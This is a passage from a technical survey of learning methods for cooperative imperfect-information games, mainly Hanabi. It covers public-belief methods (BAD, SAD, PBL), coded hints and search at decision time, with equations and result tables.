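where $\hat\pi$ is the partial policy (or one for each player if they move together), *r* the reward, *z* whatever becomes public as a result, and η the Bayesian update.

A team can play optimally if each player uses only the public belief and their own private information, and forgets the rest of the public history. Nayyar and colleagues note that the players have to do this together. If your partner's policy still depends on the full history, you may need the full history to predict their actions.

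The public belief ends the regress because everyone calculates it from the same information by the same method, so nobody has to estimate what the others think it is. But it is usually less accurate than a player's own belief. In the earlier example of a hint at a red card, the public chance that the card is a red 2 is 2 in 9. If you can see a red 2 in your partner's hand, your own estimate is 1 in 8. You still use what you see when you act, because your partial policy can assign different actions to different hands your partner might hold.

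### Why the actions not taken matter

The update η depends on the whole partial policy, including the actions it assigns to private information the player does not have. Suppose your partner sees that the card with a 0.3 chance of being playable is in fact playable, and hints at it. If their partial policy was to discard when the card is unplayable, the public belief that it is playable rises to 1. If it was to hint either way, the belief stays at 0.3.

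The coordinator takes this into account when it chooses between the two partial policies. Suppose playing the card on the next turn gains 1 point if it is playable and loses 1 if it isn't. Under the informative policy, you play the card only after a hint, which earns 0.3 points on average. Under the other policy, playing the card would lose 0.4 points on average, so you don't play it and earn nothing. A partner who considered only their own action and your card would have no reason to prefer one policy over the other.

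### The number of partial policies

Replacing actions with partial policies removes the regress but greatly increases the number of choices. Garrido-Merchán calculates that with two players, four possible private observations per player and three actions, each player has 3⁴ = 81 partial policies, which makes 6,561 pairs. With three players, eight observations and four actions, there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations for a single step.

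Only one Hanabi player acts on each turn, but that player has up to 20 actions and may see any of millions of hands, so the number of partial policies at the start of a game has more than ten million digits. Finding even a nearly optimal joint policy for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which rules out a fast algorithm that works for every game.

In very small games, a program can use the coordinator's method exactly. Sokota and colleagues tested it on six toy games called the Tiny Hanabi Suite, where each player gets one card and acts once. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, solved all six when it learned the value of partial policies for each public belief. Five learning methods that did not use public beliefs each solved between one and four of the six, even after tuning.

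### How the Bayesian Action Decoder works

The Bayesian Action Decoder, or BAD, applies the coordinator's method to full two-player Hanabi by approximating both the public belief and the choice of partial policy. Foerster and colleagues call the coordinator's problem the public belief Markov decision process. Its state consists of the public belief and the public features of the game, such as the stacks, discards and remaining tokens. Each turn has four steps:

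1. A neural network, which every player has a copy of, takes the public belief and the public features. For any hand the acting player might be looking at, it gives a probability for each action.
2. A random seed that the players agreed on before the game turns these probabilities into one definite action for each hand. The result is a deterministic partial policy that both players know.
3. The acting player looks at the partner's hand and takes the action the partial policy assigns to it.
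4. Both players update the public belief, keeping the hands for which the partial policy gives the action they saw.

Step 4 is the filter described earlier for deterministic policies. The belief then also incorporates the literal content of a hint or the identity of a played card.

In step 1 the network treats each possible hand separately, and the probability of a partial policy is the product of the probabilities of the actions it assigns to each hand. The network therefore needs only one list of action probabilities per hand, instead of one probability for each of the enormous number of partial policies. It can also calculate each list when needed, so it never has to write out a complete partial policy.

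The shared seed in step 2 solves a problem with learning to communicate by trial and error. An agent has to try different actions to find good ones, but random actions tell its partner little. Suppose the network gives a hint probability 0.9 if your card is playable and 0.2 if it isn't. If your partner draws an action privately, the belief rises from 0.30 to 0.66 after a hint, and their choice carries 0.33 bits on average. With a shared seed, you know which of four partial policies came up:

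| Partial policy | Probability | Belief after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only if playable | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Hint in either case | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Hint in neither case | 0.08 | (no hint) |
| Hint only if not playable | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Your partner's action removes all your uncertainty in 74% of cases and none in the others. It carries 0.65 bits on average, almost twice as much as before, even though your partner hints just as often. The agents can try different conventions during training and still understand each other because they switch conventions together.

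### Beliefs about one card at a time

An exact public belief would need a probability for each of the 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands. BAD instead keeps a separate distribution for each of the ten cards in the players' hands. Each distribution covers the 25 kinds of card plus the possibility that the card does not exist, which can happen in the last round, so the belief has 260 numbers in total. Foerster and colleagues define three versions of this factorised belief, which use progressively more information.

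**V0** uses only hints and card counts. For the card in position *i*, the probability that it is of kind *f* is

$$B_i(f) \propto C(f)\, H_i(f)$$

*C(f)* is the number of cards of kind *f* that are not publicly visible, and $H_i(f)$ is 1 if the hints so far allow card *i* to be of that kind and 0 otherwise. For the red card in the earlier example, this gives the literal probability of 2 in 9.

**V1** also considers what the hints about one card imply for the others. It starts from V0 and repeats the step

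$$B^{k+1}_i(f) \propto \Big( C(f) - \sum_{j \neq i} B^k_j(f) \Big)\, H_i(f)$$

Each round subtracts the copies that are probably in other positions from the number available.

**V2** adds what players can infer from each other's actions. It multiplies both the starting belief and each round of the subtraction by a likelihood $L_i(f)$, which is the estimated probability of the actions so far if card *i* were of kind *f*. As described earlier, V2 mixes 99% of this Bayesian belief with 1% of V1.

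BAD estimates the likelihoods by sampling. After each action, it draws hands from the public belief and runs the partial policy on each one. For each position and each kind of card, it then updates the likelihood:

$$L_i(f) \leftarrow L_i(f) \times \frac{\text{sampled hands with } f \text{ in position } i \text{ that lead to the observed action}}{\text{sampled hands with } f \text{ in position } i}$$

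Suppose 300 of the sampled hands have a red 2 in third position, and the partial policy gives the observed hint for 240 of them. The likelihood of a red 2 there is then multiplied by 0.8. If the policy gives the hint for only 15 of the 150 hands with a blue 4 in that position, the likelihood of a blue 4 is multiplied by 0.1, and the odds of a red 2 against a blue 4 are multiplied by eight. Foerster and colleagues used 3,000 sampled hands per update in training and 20,000 in the final test games.

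### What the factorised belief gets wrong

V0 treats cards as independent, even though they come from one deck. Suppose the red 5 and the blue 5 are the only 5s not yet on the table. You know from hints that one of your cards is the red 5, and your partner knows only that one of theirs is a 5. V0 gives your partner's card an even chance of being red or blue, although the red 5 is in your hand. V1 subtracts your card from the count, which leaves only the blue 5 for your partner.

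Foerster and colleagues call this kind of repair re-marginalising, because it recalculates the belief about each card by averaging over what the others might be. Their trained agent used 100 rounds of it. In Hanabi, the averaging reduces to the subtraction above if the program averages over the other cards before scaling the probabilities to add up to 1. This is a small approximation, because the exact calculation would scale first.

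The repair improves the belief about each card, but the belief still cannot represent how cards depend on each other. If two cards in your hand could each be the red 5 or the blue 5, the subtraction leaves both at one half. Those probabilities are correct for each card, but they don't show that one card must be red and the other blue. If you drew the two cards independently from this belief, half of your draws would contain two copies of the same 5. To handle this when sampling hands, BAD draws five times as many as it needs and keeps the first 3,000 that the deck allows.

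A partner's action can also make the probabilities for your cards depend on each other. Suppose two of your cards each have a 30% chance of being playable, independently of each other, and your partner gives a certain hint exactly when at least one of them is. After the hint, each card has a 59% chance of being playable, and the chance that neither is playable is zero. Multiplying the separate beliefs gives a 17% chance that neither is playable. Subtraction cannot correct this, because BAD stores the likelihoods separately for each card too.

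### A two-step test

Foerster and colleagues first tried an exact version of BAD on a tiny game that needs communication. Each of two players receives one of two cards and sees only their own. Player 1 chooses one of three actions. Player 2 sees that action and then also chooses one of three. If both always choose action 2, they earn 8 points whatever the cards. If player 1's action reveals their card, the players can always earn 10.

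Sokota and colleagues describe a game with these rules, Game E, and give its full payoffs. Any combination not in the table earns nothing.

| Cards (player 1, player 2) | Player 1 chooses 1 | Player 1 chooses 2 | Player 1 chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 10 if player 2 chooses 1 | 8 if player 2 chooses 2, otherwise 4 | 10 if player 2 chooses 1 |
| 1, 2 | 10 if player 2 chooses 3 | 8 if player 2 chooses 2, otherwise 4 | 10 if player 2 chooses 3 |
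| 2, 1 | 10 if player 2 chooses 3 | 8 if player 2 chooses 2, otherwise 4 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 10 if player 2 chooses 1 | 8 if player 2 chooses 2, otherwise 4 | 10 if player 2 chooses 1 |

The players can earn 10 every time only if player 1 chooses action 3 with card 1 and action 1 with card 2. Player 2 can then work out player 1's card and pick the right reply.

Learning agents can easily get stuck on the safe payoff of 8. If player 1 always chooses action 1, the action reveals nothing, and player 2 can earn only 5 on average by guessing. If player 1 usually gives the right signal but sometimes mixes up actions 1 and 3, the team averages 10 times the share of correct signals, so signalling beats 8 only if more than 80% of the signals are correct. An agent that is still exploring at random may never reach that accuracy.

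BAD clearly outscored an ordinary policy-gradient learner, which adjusts its action probabilities directly towards higher rewards. Foerster and colleagues also tried a version that reinforced both the action player 1 took and the actions it would have taken with the other card, but this did only slightly better than standard BAD. Hu and Foerster report that BAD averaged around 9.5 points and that simple independent Q-learners matched it once well set up. The game therefore shows that the method works, but not that a public belief is necessary.

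Sokota and colleagues report that BAD's approximations keep it from solving Game E. They designed CAPI, an algorithm that keeps an exact public belief and is more accurate but scales less well. For each belief, CAPI generates 10,000 candidate sets of partial policies, scores them by the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the beliefs that would follow, and selects the best.

In Trade Comm, one of the test games, two players each receive one of 12 items, and each sends one of 12 signals that the other can see. They then privately request a trade, and score 1 only if both name the correct swap. Without coordination, the best they can average is 1/144. CAPI found a perfect solution in 30 of 32 runs, with 2,000 training episodes per run. Five methods without public beliefs failed in every run, some after as many as 100 million episodes. In a small version of bridge, CAPI found the best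 solution in 18 of 32 runs, and the other methods never did. But CAPI cannot handle a game as large as Hanabi.

### Results in two-player Hanabi

For full Hanabi, Foerster and colleagues compared BAD with two recurrent networks, which have a built-in memory and can learn their own summary of past play. One received the V0 belief as an input and the other V1. BAD's own network had no memory and relied on the public belief to carry information forward. Each method trained a population of 30 agents, which copied settings from the better performers as they went. The researchers then picked the best agent and tested it on 100,000 new games. These were the averages under partial scoring:

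| Two-player agent | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| BAD | 24.174 | 58.6% |
| Recurrent network with V1 | 23.919 | 47.5% |
| Recurrent network with V0 | 23.622 | 36.5% |
| FireFlower (hand-written) | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| SmartBot (hand-written) | 23.09 | 29.5% |

BAD was the best two-player Hanabi agent of its time, and earlier published learning agents had scored around nine points lower. Simpler methods soon reached similar scores. The comparison with the recurrent networks does not isolate the effect of inference from actions, because BAD also explored differently and used a different kind of network. Better card counting, from V0 to V1, raised a recurrent network's score by 0.30 points, about as much as the further 0.26 points gained by BAD's whole method.

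Under strict scoring, the same agent averaged 23.917, which implies that the team lost all three lives in at least 1% of games. Foerster and colleagues had trained it without strict scoring, which gave it less incentive to avoid risky plays late in the game.

### The conventions BAD learned

The clearest convention in BAD's games is that a hint of "red" or "yellow" means "play your newest card", whichever cards the hint points out. After more than 80% of such hints, the other player's next move was to play the newest card. All the best agents the researchers examined used two colours this way. The convention is efficient because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn, and a single hint is enough to get it played.

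Players who received a hint of "white" or "blue" discarded their newest card in over 25% of cases. BAD also sometimes tried to play an unplayable card, losing a life to pass information to its partner.

David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, studied some of the games and described further patterns. BAD discards its newest card by default, and its partner almost always acts to prevent this if the card is a 5 or the last copy of a card the team needs. The player can therefore infer from any other move by the partner that the card is safe to discard. This inference fails when the player has a card that both know to be useless, since the player would discard that one first. In one game, a discard implied that a particular card in the other player's hand was almost certainly red, although neither player could use this information immediately.

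Wu found BAD very strong early in the game and exceptionally good at tracking inferences over many turns, but prone to small errors near the end. In one game, the team only had to play the cards it already knew about, but one player instead gave a hint that mainly made its partner less sure of the truth, and the partner then discarded a useful 4. Wu suggested that such late mistakes lose so few points on average that training barely corrected them. He based his comments on a small sample of games and was unsure about several of the rules.

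Foerster and colleagues measured how much these conventions convey by computing the cross entropy between each of the three beliefs and the players' actual cards. Cross entropy is lower when a belief gives the true card a higher probability. The V2 belief had about 40% less uncertainty than a belief based only on hints and card counts.

Foerster and colleagues also describe this result as roughly 40% of the information coming from conventions, but the measurement supports a different claim, that conventions remove roughly 40% of the uncertainty left after literal information. Suppose a card starts with 4 bits of uncertainty, literal information reduces it to 1 bit, and conventions reduce it to 0.6. Conventions have removed 40% of the remaining uncertainty but supplied only 0.4 of the 3.4 bits learned, or about 12%. The measurement also applies only to a partner who knows BAD's policy exactly.

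### Limits of the method

BAD requires its policy to be common knowledge, so both players need the same network, the same belief calculation and, while they are exploring, the same random seed. Its high scores all come from self-play, which meets these conditions. If a person said "red" just to point out a red card, BAD would probably play its newest card. It would then go on updating a public belief that the person does not share.

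The belief calculation is also specific to Hanabi. The card counts, the table of what each hint allows and the subtraction that produces V1 all rely on its rules, so a programmer would have to replace them for another game. Hu and Foerster count this as a weakness, along with the computation needed to sample thousands of hands per move and train a whole population of agents. The best BAD agent took 16.3 billion learning steps.

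Foerster and colleagues tested BAD on Hanabi with only two players, although the game allows up to five. In a two-player game, only one player can see each card in a hand, and an action can reveal information only about the other player's hand. With three or more, several players see the same card, and they can learn different things from the same action.

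## Keeping actions informative while agents learn

Agents that explore at random while they learn make their actions less informative, because a partner who cannot tell random actions from deliberate ones must give all of them less weight as evidence. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a conflict over the policy's entropy, or randomness, because exploring requires much more of it than communicating does.

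The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) uses a shared random seed to avoid the conflict between exploring and keeping actions informative, but it has to maintain a public belief and sample thousands of hands per move. Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) keeps ordinary random exploration and changes what the partner sees during training.

### How exploration blurs a belief

SAD builds on Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action from its history. The action with the highest estimate is the greedy action. Under the usual exploration scheme, called epsilon-greedy, the agent instead picks one of its |A| actions at random with probability ε. Putting the noisy likelihood given earlier into Bayes' rule gives

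$$P(\tau \mid \tau^i, a) = \frac{\big((1-\epsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[a = a^*(\tau)] + \epsilon/|A|\big)\,\mathcal{B}(\tau)}{(1-\epsilon)\,m + \epsilon/|A|}, \qquad m = \sum_{\tau'} \mathbf{1}[a = a^*(\tau')]\,\mathcal{B}(\tau')$$

Here *m* is the probability, before the action, that *a* would be the partner's greedy choice. Splitting the numerator into its two terms turns the posterior into a weighted average:

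$$P(\tau \mid \tau^i, a) = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[a = a^*(\tau)]\,\mathcal{B}(\tau)}{m} + \lambda\,\mathcal{B}(\tau), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\epsilon/|A|}{(1-\epsilon)\,m + \epsilon/|A|}$$

The fraction is the filtered belief you would reach if your partner never explored, and the other term is your old belief. The weight λ is the probability that the action you saw was picked at random. Hu and Foerster say that exploration "blurs" the posterior, because some of the old belief always remains in it.

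Suppose again that your partner has 20 actions and that their greedy policy is to give a certain hint exactly when your card is playable. The table shows your belief, after that hint, that the card is playable, for priors of 0.30 and 0.01.

| ε | Belief after the hint, prior 0.30 | Belief after the hint, prior 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

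An action that the greedy policy takes often is still a fairly reliable signal when your partner picks at random half the time (ε = 0.5). Rare signals become much less reliable. If the greedy policy calls for a hint only one time in a hundred, most of the hints you see at ε = 0.5 were chosen at random. You have little reason to act on them, so your partner gains little by sending them, and the team may never learn the convention.

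One workaround is to stop exploring early. Hu and Foerster note that Bard and colleagues cut the exploration rate ε to zero after a short opening phase, which keeps actions informative but leaves the agents few chances to discover better strategies.

### Showing the partner the greedy action

In SAD, each agent produces two actions per turn during training. The game executes one of them, chosen by the epsilon-greedy rule, and everybody sees it as usual. The other is the greedy action. It has no effect on the game, but the training program shows it to the teammates as an extra input at the next step. An observer who updates on the greedy action $a^*$ gets the clean filter back, with no ε in it:

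$$P(\tau \mid \tau^i, a^*) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[a^*(\tau) = a^*]\,\mathcal{B}(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} \mathbf{1}[a^*(\tau') = a^*]\,\mathcal{B}(\tau')}$$

Suppose your partner's greedy action is to hint at your playable card, but the random draw makes them discard instead. You see both the discard and the hint they would have given, so your belief that the card is playable rises to 1 whatever ε is.

Players could not pass each other this information in a real game, but agents can share it in training because a single program runs them all. Researchers commonly allow such sharing as long as the finished policy uses only what a player would see. In test games ε is zero, so the executed action is the greedy action, and each agent copies its partner's observed action into the extra input. For games where players see only the consequences of an action, Hu and Foerster suggest training a model to infer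 the action from those consequences.

The extra input makes training slightly unrealistic. If your partner discards at random when its greedy action was a hint, you still learn what the hint would have told you, so the discard can look better in training than it would be in a real game. This error should tend to correct itself, because if your partner's network comes to prefer the discard, the discard becomes the greedy action and you no longer learn what the hint would have told you.

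SAD's agents never calculate the formula above. Each has a recurrent network, which updates an internal memory during the game and has to learn from the game's reward what a greedy action implies. Researchers call the contents of this memory an implicit belief. Hu and Foerster use the exact update as an upper limit on how good such a belief can be, and they doubt that the network reaches it. To improve the belief, they can add an auxiliary task of predicting whether each card in the agent's own hand is playable, discardable or not certain to be either.

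### Results in the matrix game and in Hanabi

In the two-step card game, adding the greedy action as an input raised the average score of independent Q-learners from about 9.5 to 9.97 over 100 training runs. If every run had ended at either 8 points (safe play) or 10 (signalling), the share that learned to signal would have risen from about 75% to over 98%.

The gains in Hanabi are less uniform. Hu and Foerster trained each method 13 times for each number of players and played 100,000 games with every finished agent, under strict scoring. Their baselines were independent Q-learning and value decomposition networks (VDN), which train the players together by treating the team's value as the sum of individual values. SAD is VDN plus the greedy-action input, so comparing those two isolates the input's effect. These are the averages over the 13 runs, with the share of perfect games in brackets:

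| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.77 (44%) | 23.02 (26%) | 21.99 (10%) | 20.60 (2%) |
| VDN | 23.83 (45%) | 23.71 (41%) | 23.03 (24%) | 21.18 (2%) |
| SAD | 23.87 (48%) | 23.69 (41%) | 23.27 (29%) | 22.06 (7%) |

The input made no difference with three players. Hu and Foerster report significant gains in average score, perfect games or both for two, four and five players, but only the five-player gain over VDN is large compared with the variation between runs. The two-player scores differ by 0.04, about the size of the standard error.

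The auxiliary task helped only in two-player games, where the best run rose from 24.01 to 24.08. With more players it lowered the average score, to 23.56 with three players, 22.78 with four and 21.47 with five. Hu and Foerster do not explain why.

The agents may not have explored enough for random moves to make their actions much less informative. Training used 80 groups of games in parallel, each with its own exploration rate ε, ranging from 0.1 down to one in a hundred million. Only 12 groups had a rate above 1%, so most training games contained hardly any random moves.

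SAD also scores lower than hand-written programs that use a shared code to pack a message for every teammate into one hint. These programs score almost perfectly with three to five players. Hu and Foerster suggest that SAD falls short because it doesn't explore whole conventions. Its agents change one action at a time, whereas BAD's agents can try out a new convention together.

### The dispute over explicit beliefs

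Foerster and colleagues concluded from BAD's lead over two recurrent agents that computing a belief explicitly works better than leaving it to a recurrent network. A year later, Hu and Foerster's best independent Q-learner, a recurrent network with no Bayesian update and no greedy-action input, beat BAD under strict scoring:

| Best two-player agent | Average score, strict scoring | Perfect games |
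|---|---|---|
| BAD | 23.92 | 58.6% |
| Independent Q-learning | 23.97 | 50.5% |
| VDN | 23.96 | 50.3% |
| SAD | 24.01 | 52.4% |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.08 | 56.1% |

The comparison is unfair to BAD because it was trained under partial scoring, which penalizes risky plays less than strict scoring does. Hu and Foerster point out that this may explain why BAD has the most perfect games but the lowest average. Nobody has published a version of BAD trained under strict scoring, and the 0.05-point gap between BAD and the Q-learner could easily reverse.

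Both figures are also best results, so neither is an estimate of the score to expect from a single run. The 23.97 comes from the best of 13 runs, which averaged 23.77, and BAD's figure comes from the best of its 30 agents.

The results do undermine the original argument, though. In Foerster and colleagues' comparison, the weaker recurrent agent received the V0 belief (hints and card counts) and scored 23.62 under partial scoring, 0.55 points behind BAD. Hu and Foerster's Q-learner also received V0 and had a recurrent network. It would have scored at least 23.97 under the same rule, because partial scoring can only raise an agent's average. Changing the learning method therefore closed at least 0.35 points of the 0.55-point gap, so much of BAD's lead seems to reflect how the recurrent agent learned rather than its lack of an explicit belief.

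Every agent in the table received V0 or something better, so the dispute is only about how to draw inferences from the partner's choices. Nobody showed that a network could count cards unaided at this level.

Later results also weaken the case for SAD's extra input. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that adjusts action probabilities directly in small steps. During training, a separate network that estimated the value of each position saw the player's own cards, but the policy did not, and no agent saw greedy actions. The best two-player agent scored 24.23, against SAD's 24.01. With five players, PPO averaged 23.04 over runs, against 22.06 for SAD. SAD led only in the best four-player run, 23.81 to 23.71.

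PPO explores by sampling from its own policy, which usually becomes less random during training, so its actions may become more informative without any special treatment. Hiding the player's cards from the value network did not hurt PPO with two players, but with five it averaged only 20.75.

Explicit beliefs are also useful because a program can inspect them or sample possible hands from them. Some recent systems therefore train a belief model as well as a policy. The Hanabi agent in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) has a recurrent policy network with 5.9 million parameters and a separate, slightly larger belief network that predicts the player's cards one at a time.

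In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), a recurrent belief module learns to predict the partner's behaviour and location from correct answers that are available only in training. The policy receives the prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, but the policy's training signal cannot alter the belief module. This keeps the module predicting the partner instead of learning whatever features raise the score.

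### Paying agents to be understood

SAD makes deliberate actions readable but gives an agent no direct reason to choose a revealing one. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, add that reason to the reward. Their method, Policy Belief Learning (PBL), trains two networks in turn:

- The belief module takes the public history, including the partner's past actions, and predicts the partner's private information. It learns from games the agents play with each other, where the training program knows the right answer.
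- The policy takes the player's own private information, the public state and the belief module's prediction, and gives a probability for each action.

Whenever the policy changes, its actions change in meaning and the belief module goes out of date, so PBL alternates between them until they settle. The policy's reward has an extra term for helping the partner to a better belief. Let $x^i$ be player *i*'s private information, $b^j_{t+1}$ partner *j*'s belief about it after *i* acts, and $b^{j,*}$ the best belief *j* has held so far. Then

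$$r_c = \mathrm{KL}\big(x^i \,\|\, b^{j,*}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(x^i \,\|\, b^j_{t+1}\big) = \log \frac{b^j_{t+1}(x^i)}{b^{j,*}(x^i)}, \qquad r = r_e + \alpha\, r_c$$

Here $r_e$ is the ordinary reward from the game and α sets the weight of the extra term. The second form of $r_c$ holds because the true distribution puts all its probability on one value, so its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a belief is minus the logarithm of the probability the belief gives that value.

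Suppose your partner hints with probability 0.9 if your card is playable and 0.2 if it isn't. If the card is playable, a hint raises your belief in the truth from 0.30 to 0.66, and your partner gets a reward of 1.13 bits. If it isn't, the same hint lowers your belief in the truth from 0.70 to 0.34, and your partner gets a penalty of 1.04 bits.

The reward compares the partner's belief with the best belief so far, rather than the previous one. A player who confuses the partner therefore loses reward on every turn until the partner's belief recovers, and earns nothing for restoring it.

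The extra term rewards any true information, useful or not, so a large α can distract a team from winning. In the main experiment, Tian and colleagues started α at 5 and gradually reduced it. The term is used only in training, so the agents don't need access to each other's beliefs during play.

PBL roughly matched BAD on the two-step card game and clearly beat an ordinary policy-gradient learner. Tian and colleagues also tested it on bridge bidding, which is harder. Two partners each hold 13 cards and take turns to bid. Each bid either passes or proposes how many tricks they will win and with which trump suit. The last proposal becomes the contract, so every bid both informs the partner and may commit the pair. Tian and colleagues simplified the game by making the opponents always pass, and scored each contract by calculating how play would go if everyone could see all the cards.

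They compared PBL with three reduced versions, each trained six times and tested on 30,000 deals:

- A player that ignored its partner learned fastest at first but soon stopped improving, and PBL overtook it after about 400 rounds of training.
- A version without the extra reward also started faster, then improved more slowly than PBL.
- A version that trained the belief module only once finished behind PBL.

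An earlier bridge program, PQL, relied on a fixed limit on the number of bids and a hand-written rule for choosing the final contract. Its score dropped sharply without the rule. Tian and colleagues say they could have added such aids to reach the best possible scores, but wanted to test a general method.

The bids developed clear meanings. Bridge players count an ace as 4 points, a king as 3, a queen as 2 and a jack as 1, so an average hand has 10. For some opening bids, the table compares the bidder's average hand with what the partner's belief module inferred from the bid.

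| Opening bid | Points in the suit named | Partner's belief | Points in the whole hand | Partner's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | – | – | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| One club | 4.8 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| One heart | 4.7 | 4.7 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| One spade | 4.5 | 4.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Three no-trumps | – | – | 18.3 | 18.5 |

The averages match closely, so the partner had learned the convention, though a belief can be right on average and still be vague about a single deal. The order of the bids also carried meaning, since players scored worse when they could remember only the latest bid.

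In these experiments both players used the same belief module, so each could check exactly how the other would interpret an action. Tian and colleagues removed the shared module in a game they call Silent Guide. The Guide, which can only move, knows which of three landmarks the Listener should reach, and both lose more points the farther the Listener is from it. The Guide trains its own belief module on different data from the Listener's and uses that module to estimate what the Listener will conclude.

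With the extra reward, the Guide learned to go to the right landmark and the Listener learned to follow. Without it, the Listener ignored the Guide and stopped midway between the three landmarks. The trained Guide also worked with a Listener that had no belief module. But the method assumes that the partner draws roughly the same conclusions as the Guide would, and Tian and colleagues did not test what happens as the two agents' belief modules diverge.

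### Information rewards in Hanabi and later work

A Hanabi player can see the partner's cards, so it can judge its own hints without any privileged information. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2021) uses this to build a similar reward. The agent estimates what its partner believes about the partner's own cards. It must also guess its own hand, because the partner can see it. For speed, it assumes that it holds its most likely hand. It earns a reward when the estimated belief moves closer to the partner's actual cards.

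Within 100 million steps, their agent averaged 21.43 points with two players and 18.49 with five, against 20.64 and 15.26 for Rainbow, a standard Q-learning agent. Giving the agent its estimate of the partner's belief without the reward brought no improvement. The best reward weight tried was 2, and scores fell sharply at weights above 10, probably because the agents spent all their hint tokens describing each other's cards in full.

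Unlike PBL, this method rewards only literal information, because Fuchs and colleagues calculate the partner's belief from hints and card counts alone, with no model of why anyone gave a hint. Conventions get no credit, so a player who says "red" to mean "play your newest card" is rewarded only for what the hint reveals about the colours.

More recent work has mostly tried the idea elsewhere or found its benefit hard to isolate:

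- In a paper for *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a collection of workshop papers, Jayakody, Rosati and Rajendran gave PPO agents in Hanabi two extra rewards, one that the agents learned for themselves and one for reaching unfamiliar situations. The combination beat plain PPO over ten runs (p = 0.013), but not significantly the novelty reward alone (p = 0.061). The learned reward had a weight of only 0.01 and did nothing noticeable by itself.
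- Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, study two agents that move around a circle and sense only when they cross something. Each earns a reward when its movements predict what it senses next and when what it senses predicts its next movements. In one task, only the first agent knew which half of the circle the second should be in, and only the first earned points for it. The second cooperated when both agents had the extra reward and did not cooperate without it.
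- *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards a language-model agent on each turn for raising its own belief in the correct answer. There is no partner to inform, but the reward has nearly the same form as PBL's. It never falls below zero, so the agent pays nothing for a temporary loss of confidence.

### Choosing the code in advance

A team can also avoid the interpretation problem by fixing the meaning of its signals. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, use the choice of hint as a code, whatever cards the hint touches. One network decides when to hint, another decides what message to send, and a fixed table maps each message to a hint. The receiver decodes the hint with the same table, which works as a separating policy that everyone knows.

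With several teammates, one hint can carry a different message for each of them. Suppose there are eight possible messages and a player wants to send 3, 5 and 6 to three teammates. These add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by eight, so the player gives the hint that stands for 6. Each teammate can see the other two hands and work out what messages those players should get. The teammate who should get 3 subtracts 5 and 6 from 6, which gives −5, and adds eight to get 3. Mathematicians use the same trick in puzzles where people deduce the colour of their own hat.

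In four-player Hanabi, Wang and colleagues' best agent averaged 24.91 points, against 23.81 for the best SAD agent. They took the best of more than three runs. The trick helps less with two players, because there is only one receiver.

The agents trained first with an open channel for sending messages directly, and learned the coded hints afterwards. This delays the conflict between exploring and communicating until the agents have learned what information to send. The literal content of the hints still has some value. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the table and retrained only the action policy, some shuffled versions scored better than the original, presumably because their hints happened to point out more useful cards. A partner without the table would have only that literal content to use, and the agents choose hints with little regard for it.

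## Learned beliefs and search at decision time

A player who can sample possible hands from a belief can also use that belief to plan. Before moving, the player simulates how the game might go after each available action and picks the action that does best on average.

### From a belief to a move

The simulations need a policy that both players have agreed on, which Lerer and colleagues call the blueprint. The searching player samples a hand from the belief, tries each legal action with it, and lets both simulated players follow the blueprint until the game ends. Over many sampled hands, the average final score estimates the value of each action:

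$$Q(\tau^i, a) = \sum_{\tau} \mathcal{B}^i(\tau)\, Q_{\pi_b}(\tau, a)$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the blueprint and $Q_{\pi_b}(\tau, a)$ is the expected final score if the true course of the game is τ, the player takes action *a*, and everyone follows the blueprint afterwards.

Suppose you are deciding whether to play or discard the card with a 0.3 prior chance of being playable, and simulations give these average scores:

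| Action | Card is playable | Card is not playable | Average at belief 0.30 | Average at belief 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play it | 24.0 | 22.5 | 22.95 | 23.49 |
| Discard it | 22.8 | 23.4 | 23.22 | 23.00 |

Without a hint you should discard the card. After a hint that raises your belief to 0.66, you should play it.

In the basic form of SPARTA, Lerer and colleagues' method, one player searches and the other always follows the blueprint. The searcher therefore knows the partner's policy exactly and can filter the possible hands after every action.

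The partner reads the searcher's moves as if they came from the blueprint, which may be a mistake. The simulated partner makes the same mistake, so a clever hint that would lead the partner to play the wrong card will get low simulated scores.

The program runs at least 100 simulations per action, then stops simulating actions that are clearly worse than the best one. It departs from the blueprint only if the gain is more than 0.05 points. These two rules cut the number of simulations tenfold.

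Lerer and colleagues prove that search cannot do much worse than the blueprint if it runs enough simulations:

$$V_{\text{search}} - V_{\text{blueprint}} \ge -\frac{2\,T\,\Delta\,|A|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

*T* is the maximum length of the game, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of actions and *N* the number of simulations per move. The bound is very loose in practice. For a 60-turn Hanabi game with 20 actions and scores from 0 to 25, ruling out a loss of more than one point would take 3.6 billion simulations per move, while one-player search uses about 150,000 in a whole game. The better evidence is the measured scores, shown here with the share of perfect games in brackets:

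| Two-player blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both search jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written) | 22.99 (30%) | 24.21 (59%) | 24.46 (65%) |
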